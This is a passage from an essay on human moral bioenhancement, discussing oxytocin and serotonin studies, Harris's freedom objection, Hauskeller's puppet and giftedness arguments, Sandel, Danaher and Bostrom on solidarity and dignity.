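Most of these experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Anomaly writes that spraying a room with oxytocin, a hormone involved in attachment, leads the first player to offer more and the second to accept smaller shares. He cites a magazine article by Paul Zak, who studies the biology of economic behaviour.

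Zak's original experiment was different. Zak, Stanton and Ahmadi (2007), in *Oxytocin Increases Generosity in Humans*, gave 34 men oxytocin through a nasal inhaler and another 34 salt water, and neither the men nor the experimenters knew who had received which. An hour later, each man decided how much of $10 to offer an anonymous stranger, and the smallest offer he would accept from one. Men on oxytocin offered $4.86 on average, against $4.03 in the other group. But they were no more willing to accept low offers. Their average minimum was $3.03, against $2.91 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

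The paper became known for finding that oxytocin made people 80 per cent more generous. Zak and colleagues counted as generous only the part of an offer above $2.97, the average minimum that the players would accept. This part rose from $1.06 to $1.89, while the offers themselves rose by 21 per cent. The men also played the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse the offer, and oxytocin made no clear difference ($3.77 against $3.58). Zak and colleagues think the hormone increases empathy, which has more influence when a player has to imagine how the other will react. But if oxytocin makes men more generous only towards people who can punish them by rejecting an offer, it is not clear that it makes them morally better.

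According to Anomaly, Hauskeller also mentions a study suggesting that selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common type of antidepressant, may have similar effects. The closest experiments are by Molly Crockett and her colleagues. The blog post *Retaliation for unfairness* (Bownds, 2008) describes one in which they temporarily lowered the brain chemical serotonin in 20 volunteers. The volunteers became more likely to reject offers of 30 and 20 per cent of the money, though their mood and their judgements of what was fair stayed the same. In a later experiment, volunteers who took the SSRI citalopram, which enhances serotonin, were less likely to reject unfair offers.

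It is hard to say whether this is a moral improvement. A player who turns down a mean offer gives up money to punish unfairness, which helps keep people cooperative. A drug that makes people accept 20 per cent benefits those who make such low offers. Citalopram also made people less likely to approve of killing one person to save several, a result discussed in *Normal Human Variation*. Many followers of Kant would call that an improvement, though many utilitarians would call it a decline. Sparrow objects that calling these drugs moral enhancers takes one side in a dispute about what morality is. By the same reasoning, he says, alcohol and marijuana would also make people more moral, since they can temporarily make someone loving or brave.

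The serotonin findings have held up fairly well. *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game* reports that two other drugs with strong effects on serotonin also made people reject fewer unfair offers, and that people on MDMA offered more.

The record for oxytocin is much more mixed, though most of the later work measures trust rather than generosity, which Zak measured. A 2005 study had found that the hormone increases trust, but *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that by 2015 six studies had failed to replicate the finding. In 2020, a large study co-written by the 2005 study's senior author concluded that researchers could no longer endorse the general claim that oxytocin increases trust. Charlotte Kroll and her colleagues then tested 211 people, pooled their data with the 2020 results, and reported no meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior.

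Newer work suggests that oxytocin's effect depends on who takes it. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (August 2026), Vogt, Bengart and colleagues recruited 359 men who were slow to trust others and found that oxytocin made them behave about 15 per cent more trustingly. In *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (August 2026), Dolan describes a study in which the hormone increased donations by people who had suffered more adversity as children. *The other side of the coin* lists earlier findings that oxytocin can increase envy, favouritism towards one's own group and aggression towards outsiders. The last two effects would be especially unwelcome to Persson and Savulescu, who hope to reduce hostility between groups.

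If a government gave everyone oxytocin today, the drug would probably change only some people, and it might make some of them worse, much as Hauskeller feared. This is evidence against existing drugs, but someone may invent a better one. The point about exploitation would apply even to a perfect drug, but it is a reason to treat everybody rather than nobody, so it again gives advocates of moral enhancement a reason to favour compulsion.

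### Harris and the freedom to fall

Harris disagreed with Persson and Savulescu, although he regards enhancement in general as a duty. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argued that the only reliable ways to improve people morally are upbringing, education and forms of cognitive enhancement that work on thinking in general. He and the bioethicist Sarah Chan wrote that they would welcome "good pills" that improved on these methods, but that such pills seemed as far off as ever.

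Harris's deeper objection comes from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if people could not choose to do wrong, doing right would not be a choice either, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He thinks moral enhancement would take away this freedom to fall.

Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, then moral enhancement leaves them free and just determines them to do right more often. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then their freedom will keep any treatment from being fully effective. They add that a thoroughly decent person already finds some acts psychologically impossible, and nobody thinks she is less free than someone who is sometimes tempted by them.

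They imagine the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's decisions and changes a person's mind only when he is about to do something seriously wrong. Someone who never decides to do such a thing lives exactly as she would without the machine. The idea resembles an older example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones decides to shoot Smith. A man called Black is secretly ready to manipulate Jones into shooting if he hesitates, but Jones doesn't hesitate. Jones seems responsible for the shooting even though he could not have avoided it.

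Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, reads Harris as dissatisfied with the God Machine because responsible people need choices that are not only free but also make a difference to what happens. Under the God Machine, the murder will not take place whatever anyone decides. But Pugh notes that prisons restrict freedom of action too, and most people accept them. It is also hard to see why a would-be murderer's freedom should count for more than his victim's life. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, likewise argue that preventing harm to victims justifies the machine's restrictions.

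Harris later narrowed his objection. In *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, Diéguez and Véliz (2017) quote him as saying that some forms of moral enhancement would leave room for freedom, and that he objects to those that bypass reasoning and act directly on attitudes. They reply with an experiment on 60 Dutch students, in which mild electrical stimulation of the front of the brain weakened unconscious bias against Moroccan names. The stimulation bypassed reasoning, since it gave the students no arguments, yet it seems to have given them more control over a reaction they might not want. A single small experiment can't settle the matter, but it shows that bypassing reasoning is not the same as reducing freedom.

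### Puppets and Little Alex

Hauskeller agrees with Harris that moral enhancement threatens freedom but disagrees about why. On page 51, he writes that people engineered to think and feel a certain way would be "mere puppets hanging from strings". They would be unfree mainly because other people had decided for them what evil is and programmed them accordingly, and less because they could not do evil. On this view, the reply that virtuous people are free does not answer the objection, because nobody programmed them.

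Anomaly finds this provocative but implausible. He says biology already "engineers" us by giving us certain moral dispositions, and it would be strange if deliberately changing them made us less able to act as we wish. But this comparison leaves out Hauskeller's complaint, which is about some people deciding for others. Evolution has no aims for how anyone should behave, and no interests that a more obedient population would serve.

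Sparrow develops a similar complaint using the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. Pettit imagines a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow argues that, in the same way, whoever can stop people from forming murderous intentions could use the same technique to control their other motives. The God Machine would therefore take away people's freedom even if it never intervened.

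Parents and teachers are also people who shape children's morals. Following Habermas, Sparrow answers that education works mostly through language, so a teacher must in principle be ready to justify what she teaches, and the pupil may answer back. A drug works without this exchange. The difference is real, but much of a child's upbringing also works without reasons, through habit and example. Pugh mentions a naval prison that painted holding cells a particular shade of pink because studies suggested that the colour calmed violent men. If painting the cells is acceptable, critics of moral enhancement need to explain why an equally mild drug is not.

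The image of strings also fits the God Machine better than it fits genetic selection. A person who controls the machine can keep using it for as long as it runs, but parents who choose a gene for their child cannot adjust it later. The child is therefore not in the position of Pettit's slave, though she may resent the choice and, as an adult, reject the values behind it.

The best-known example in this debate is Alex, the violent teenager in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Hauskeller's third chapter opens with the prison chaplain's warning to him, "Never again will you have the desire to commit acts of violence". The treatment actually makes Alex sick whenever he begins to form a violent intention, so he cannot carry it out. As Pugh explains, this restricts what Alex can do more than what he can choose, and he may keep all his bad motives. The philosopher Thomas Douglas holds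 that a moral enhancement must lead to better motives, so the treatment would not count as one by his definition. It is therefore a poor guide to what Persson and Savulescu propose, though the chaplain's words describe their aim quite well.

Hauskeller developed the example in "The 'Little Alex' Problem", a 2013 article in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, and in a 2017 paper, "Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?" Pugh counts him among the critics of Harris's "freedom to fall", and reports that in the 2017 paper Hauskeller found Harris's appeal to the importance of virtue convincing only for people who believe in God. Believers have long argued that God permits evil because a world of free people is better than a world of harmless ones. Without God, it is harder to explain why anyone should tolerate murders for the sake of the murderers' moral standing.

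Danaher (2018), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, argues that the Little Alex problem fails for two reasons. He reconstructs the problem as an argument that moral enhancement would undermine moral freedom, which would be bad because moral freedom is a great good. Danaher denies that moral freedom is good in itself. He thinks it is more likely to be an "axiological catalyst", something that affects the value of other things. For example, a present means more if the giver was free to keep it, and cruelty is worse if the cruel person was free to stop. On this view, the freedom to be cruel has no value of its own to protect.

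This does not fully solve the problem, because if good deeds are worth more when people do them freely, removing freedom makes every good deed worth less. That loss could be serious even if freedom has no value by itself, so Danaher would have to show that the harm prevented is greater. This is easy to believe of murder, but less so of small unkindnesses, which do little harm and which people are free to commit in ordinary life.

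His second reason, that moral enhancement need not undermine freedom, therefore matters more. It is plausible when people choose the treatment. Sparrow agrees that someone who takes a drug to strengthen her better motives may become more autonomous, and that the worst to fear is "the tyranny of an earlier self over a later self". Some recent discussion concerns drugs that people already take by choice. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, published in January 2025, sets out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments for and against using psychedelics for moral enhancement. Hauskeller's puppet argument has little force when a man takes psilocybin to become kinder to his family. But Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement to stop people who would use a weapon of mass destruction, and those people are unlikely to ask for it.

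## Hubris, dignity and the idea of life as a gift

Most of the arguments so far concern what enhancement would do to the people who receive it. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, worries more about what it does to the people who seek it. He made this case in a 2004 magazine article and a 2007 book, both called *The Case Against Perfection*, and Hauskeller defends it in the tenth chapter of *Better Humans?*

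In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, Sandel supposes that steroids are safe and available to every baseball player, so nobody gets hurt or gains an unfair advantage. He still finds something troubling about their use. One explanation is that the drugs take the achievement away from the player. If computer chips in a batter's body timed every swing perfectly, the home runs would belong to the inventor of the chips. But Sandel thinks the deeper danger is too much control, not too little. Enhancement expresses what he calls a drive to mastery, the aspiration to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. He also speaks of "hyper-agency", which John Danaher later defined as a condition in which people can choose nearly every aspect of their own agency.

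People with this drive lose sight of what Sandel calls giftedness, the fact that our talents and powers are not wholly our own doing. Baseball fans admire Pete Rose, who had no great natural gifts, for his determination, but they also admire Joe DiMaggio for the effortless grace he was born with. Parents learn a similar lesson from children they did not design, and Sandel borrows the phrase "openness to the unbidden" for the attitude it teaches. He thinks parents who choose their child's traits lose this openness, along with some humility and sympathy, even if the child is unharmed. In his book he adds that people who know they owe their success partly to luck are less likely to assume that the rich deserve to be rich.

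Sandel supports his view with the example of caged hens. If scientists removed the gene that makes hens want to roam, the hens would suffer less and lay more eggs, yet many people would object. He concludes that even animal life is a gift that we may not control without limit. But people may object because the change benefits the egg farmer. Parents who want to give their daughter a better memory are acting for her sake, so unease about the hens may not extend to the parents' choice.

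### The objections

Sandel's argument has critics on both sides of the enhancement debate. Harris says he does not regard humility as a virtue. The transhumanist philosopher Max More thinks religion has held people back by teaching them to abase themselves: "We can look up while on our knees, but we cannot walk forward." Hauskeller (2011) answers Sandel's main critics in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*. The book's tenth chapter, *Being at home in the world* (2013), follows that paper closely, starting in almost the same words.

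Leon Kass shares Sandel's distrust of enhancement but points out that nature also gives us smallpox, malaria and cancer, so calling things gifts does not tell us which to accept and which to fight. He wants respect specifically for "the special gift that is our own given nature". Bostrom replies that this nature includes our susceptibility to disease and our capacity for murder and genocide, and that if Mother Nature had been a real parent, she would have gone to jail for child abuse. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan objects that a gift needs a giver, and that without God there isn't one.

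Hauskeller admits that Sandel's reasoning does not seem conclusive. He agrees that our talents are not wholly our own doing, and thinks they never will be, because a person must already have some abilities to choose and create new ones. But it does not follow that we should leave our talents alone. Sandel also says that not everything is open to any use we like. If he means that some uses are impossible, nobody needs a warning against them, and if he means that some are wrong, he has to explain why. Hauskeller looks for the explanation in gratitude.

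### Gifts without a giver

Hauskeller replies to Kass by distinguishing the gifted from the merely given. Everything people are born with is given, but a gift must also be good for the person who receives it, or at least seem so. A healthy body can be a gift, but a disease normally isn't one. He allows exceptions, such as the case of the actor Michael J. Fox, who called his Parkinson's disease a gift because it directed him towards what is right and good.

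A gift is also something nobody can earn or demand. Hauskeller thinks transhumanists forget this, and quotes an old version of Bostrom's website that looked forward to experiencing life "as it should have been all along", as if people had a right to a better one. Finally, the recipient should keep a gift, unlike a loan, and take care of it. She may also feel she ought to give something in return, though the giver has no right to expect it.

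In a blog post, *Can the Giftedness Argument be Salvaged?* (2013), Danaher warns that defining gifts as good things risks assuming what Hauskeller needs to prove. He also worries that people can rationalise almost any misfortune into a gift, which would blur the distinction again.

The distinction answers Kass's point about malaria, but if only good things are gifts, people must decide what is good before they know what to be grateful for, so giftedness cannot guide the decision. It also offers little guidance on improving things that are already good. Someone who inherits a piano can show her gratitude by tuning it. Hauskeller leaves room for this by distinguishing cultivating something from leaving it behind, but a drug that improves a good memory seems more like tuning the piano than throwing it out.

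Caplan's objection is harder to answer. Hauskeller replies that people often feel grateful without having anyone to thank, for example for healthy children or for being able to walk. When atheists say "Thank God I'm an atheist!", he argues, "God" is only a placeholder that the grammar requires. The philosopher Robert Solomon described this feeling as an extension of the gratitude people feel towards one another, but Hauskeller thinks it is the more basic of the two. A child who learns to say "thank you" has learned a ritual, but she can feel grateful to another person only if she can already appreciate something good as undeserved.

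Hauskeller says that to refute him, someone would have to show that people could be grateful to each other without ever being grateful for life or the beauty of the world. He doubts that such a community is possible. But he also thinks that people probably couldn't be grateful to the universe and never to one another. If the two kinds of gratitude always occur together, this does not show which comes first.

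Hauskeller insists (p. 175) that gratitude for being alive is neither derivative nor metaphorical. Anomaly replies that gratitude to the universe is misplaced unless the universe, or God, created us intentionally and for our benefit. Otherwise, he thinks, Hauskeller is describing gladness, and being glad to be alive does not settle whether we should improve life, either by education and exercise or by changing genes. Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, a reply to Sandel, goes further. He calls it a kind of idolatry to treat something as literally a gift when nobody intended it, and says that people who honestly face a purposeless universe will feel anxious and alienated, not at home.

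Hauskeller needs more than gladness, because gladness creates no obligation. A farmer who is glad of the rain, for example, owes nobody anything. But recognising one's luck can still be a reason for generosity. A healthy woman may reflect that she did nothing to deserve better health than her sick neighbour, and help him for that reason. This argument avoids Caplan's objection, but it relies only on her health being undeserved, so it doesn't need the idea of a gift.

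### From gratitude to solidarity

Hauskeller argues that gratitude holds communities together. A customer and a shop assistant may thank each other, but each gets what the bargain entitles them to, so neither feels especially grateful and no bond forms between them. Gifts do create a bond, and people often respond to them by giving to somebody else. Children who appreciate what their parents gave them may give as much to their own children, and blood donors help strangers because they feel they have received plenty of good themselves. People who believe that everything they have is their own doing have no reason to be grateful and so, he concludes, no reason to help others.

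Danaher, in *Human Enhancement, Social Solidarity and the Distribution of Responsibility*, restates and criticizes this argument. He contrasts two kinds of exchange. In the first, Bill would sell his car for £1,000, Alan would pay £1,500, and they agree on £1,250. Both gain, and either can go to court if the other fails to deliver. In the second, which Danaher calls a solidarity exchange, Alan donates his rare type of blood because he is grateful for his own good health, and he has no right to anything in return. Danaher grants for the sake of argument that enhancement encourages people to believe in or pursue hyperagency, and asks whether donations like Alan's would then stop.

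That depends on whether gratitude is necessary for solidarity or only one route to it. Danaher thinks that empathy, sympathy and trust may also lead people to help each other. This is plausible, since someone who pulls a stranger out of a river is probably not thinking about her own good fortune. He also argues that gratitude doesn't need gifts, because a collector may be very grateful to a dealer who sells him a rare book. Hauskeller had partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he says that a shopkeeper and his customers can be grateful to each other, but only because each regards what they receive as worth more than what they give, and so as a gift. But the collector could still feel this gratitude in a world full of enhancement.

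Danaher's more ambitious reply is that enhancement could increase gratitude. He cites studies linking gratitude with passing favours on to others, and notes that people seem able to become more grateful through simple techniques such as keeping a gratitude diary. He also mentions oxytocin as a way of increasing empathy and trust, though its mixed record makes it a poor candidate. One objection is that gratitude produced by such techniques would not be authentic. Danaher answers that someone may want to be more grateful but have biases that get in the way, so a technique that overcomes them may bring her closer to her true self. This answer works best for the diary, which directs her attention to good things that have happened to her. A drug that made her feel grateful whatever had happened would be harder to defend.

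Danaher also warns against valuing solidarity too highly. If paying donors increases the supply of blood, the benefit may outweigh any damage to solidarity. But Danaher thereby concedes that something of value may be lost, which is all that Hauskeller claims.

The most serious threat to solidarity that Danaher discusses comes from blame, and it does not depend on gratitude. In an example he takes from the philosopher Saskia Nagel, nobody blames an employee of normal ability who loses concentration under great stress, but people may blame her if she could have taken modafinil and chose not to. If enhancement makes more failures seem avoidable, people may feel less obliged to help those who fail. Similarly, courts can already hold a diabetic driver responsible for an accident if he neglected his medication.

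Danaher thinks a society that noticed this danger could share responsibility more fairly, and perhaps even strengthen people's sense of solidarity. In a post for the IEET he adds that people do not usually blame the disabled for failing to use technology that might help them. The driver may attract more blame because he endangers others. If so, a surgeon who refuses a drug that would keep her alert is more likely to be blamed in an enhanced society than a slow learner who refuses one that would help him study.

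Hauskeller also thinks about death in terms of passing gifts on. If life is a gift, people owe something for it, and they can best repay it by eventually making room for others. He says that people who want to abolish ageing value life so much that they want to keep it, while their critics value it so much that they want others to have it too. This contrast is unfair to anyone who wants longer lives for everybody. Making room also matters only if room is limited. The argument is stronger against living forever than against living longer, because a person who dies at 160 still makes room for others, though later than one who dies at 80.

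### Unwise or wrong

The moral philosopher Frances Kamm objected that people who promote enhancement do not usually want mastery, and that even if they did, a bad motive would not make the enhancement itself wrong. Hauskeller answers that she misunderstands Sandel, who is calling enhancement unwise, not impermissible. People who lose their sense of giftedness lead poorer lives, though they do not become wicked. This can happen whatever their motives, because the drive to mastery is a habit of mind that can spread through a whole society. Janning reports that, near the end of the chapter, Hauskeller says "a lively appreciation of giftedness" may well be a precondition of the good life (p. 181).

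This claim is milder than Sandel's. Sandel writes about "the moral problem with enhancement" and says that designing a child disfigures the relation between parent and child. Hauskeller's version is easier to defend, but it gives people less reason to avoid enhancement. He says enhancement always harms the people who carry it out, even when it doesn't harm the people they enhance. Suppose parents could safely give their daughter a much better memory and she would benefit from it. If they would lose only some of their own humility, generous parents might well accept that.

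Kahane doubts that the parents would lose even that. He argues that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness. Parents who try to give a child a good life serve her welfare, which does not depend on what they happen to want. If they only wanted to impose an arbitrary will, they could pick her traits at random, as the natural genetic lottery does. He adds that in vitro fertilization is unpleasant and uncertain, so parents who go through it are likely to become more aware of what they cannot control.

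Kamm also suggested that enhancement would leave fewer people badly off, so there would be less need for solidarity. Hauskeller replies that solidarity is valuable in itself, and that people who never needed one another would be independent but lonely. That seems right, but solidarity does not require anyone to be badly off. Healthy neighbours with good jobs, for example, still look after each other's children.

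Another objection, from Allen Buchanan, is that even extreme enhancement would leave plenty outside human control, so people would always have things to appreciate as gifts. Hauskeller answers that this is not certain. He says that many advocates hope for complete control, and that if they cannot have it, they lose one of their main reasons for enhancement. But he has already said that our talents will never be wholly our own doing, and *Becoming truly human* begins from C. S. Lewis's view that complete control over nature is impossible.

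His other, better answer is that people may still have much to be grateful for but stop noticing it, because they trust technology to make them happy. Researchers could test this psychological claim, but Danaher wrote in his IEET post that he had seen no studies showing that enhancement leads people to think everything is under their control.

### Mozart and Muzak

Hauskeller thinks that a sense of giftedness also helps people see what is good in their present lives. He quotes a saying from a 1772 poem by Voltaire, that the better is the enemy of the good. Voltaire was advising his readers to guard what they had, though many people take the saying as a call for constant improvement. Hauskeller adds that when people compare a good thing with a better one, they start to see the good thing as worse.

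His main example comes from Bostrom's essay about wanting to become posthuman. Bostrom imagines someone celebrating a 170th birthday and listening to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak" (bland background music). Hauskeller takes this to mean that Mozart, Shakespeare and Leonardo da Vinci would bore us. He asks whether Mozart's greatness can really be "entirely comparative" (p. 177, quoted by Janning). If it is, he argues, the same must be true of posthuman music, since there could always be something better. In that case, he sees no good reason to exchange our present condition for a posthuman one, unless we would enjoy life much more.

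But something can be good in itself and still less good than something else. An hour of happiness is good in itself, even though two hours are normally better. Mozart's music could likewise have intrinsic value even if some later music had more. Bostrom ranks the two, but he does not say that either gets its value from the ranking.

Hauskeller sometimes makes the stronger claim that the good things we have been given have absolute value in Kant's sense, which allows no comparison. If that were true of Mozart, no posthuman music could be better. But it would also be hard to say that Mozart is better than Muzak, which Hauskeller clearly believes. If the value of music were purely comparative, we would still have a reason to prefer the new music if it were better.

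If value were purely comparative, we could never hope to have enough, and here Hauskeller has a stronger argument. He asks why people who cannot find enough joy in their present lives should be satisfied later, when something better will still be possible. In another post for the IEET, Danaher suggests that becoming posthuman might just mean trading one set of intrinsic goods for another, but he thinks Hauskeller may be right about the restless attitude behind the wish to become posthuman. Not everyone who seeks improvement has this attitude, though. An amateur violinist, for example, may practise every day and love the way she already plays.

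Enhancement might even help people enjoy Mozart. Bostrom imagines that early in the process you hear layers in music that you had missed, and still find your old gossip magazines amusing, though in a different way. But you also stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and find new friends who can discuss more important things. The loss of the old friends supports Hauskeller better than the music does. A better talker cannot simply replace an old friend, because a friend is more than a source of conversation. People can have good reason to keep what they value even when something better is available. That is a reason to avoid changes that would end a friendship or a marriage, but not a reason to refuse sharper hearing.

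### Dignity

Hauskeller does not devote a chapter to dignity, and his 2011 defence of giftedness does not rely on it. Sandel is also cautious about the idea, saying that people who think enhancement threatens human dignity still have to explain which part of human freedom or flourishing it would damage.

Hauskeller comes closest to discussing dignity when he claims that some things have absolute value. Bostrom (2008) explains in *Dignity and Enhancement* that Kant used the word dignity for a value that all persons have and that no price can match. Hauskeller extends this kind of value to talents, music and the beauty of nature. This does not deny dignity to posthumans, who could be persons too, so it is no objection to Bostrom's earlier defence of posthuman dignity. In that defence, Bostrom argues that posthumans could have dignity in two senses, as moral status and as a kind of excellence.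 Francis Fukuyama had feared that creating enhanced people would deprive some ordinary humans of equal status. Bostrom answers that Western societies have already extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and could extend it again without taking it from anyone.

Dignity as excellence comes in degrees, and Bostrom thinks enhancement could raise or lower it. Better self-control might make a person more dignified, but much greater compassion might disturb her composure and so make her less dignified. Hauskeller similarly feared that such compassion would make her less cheerful.
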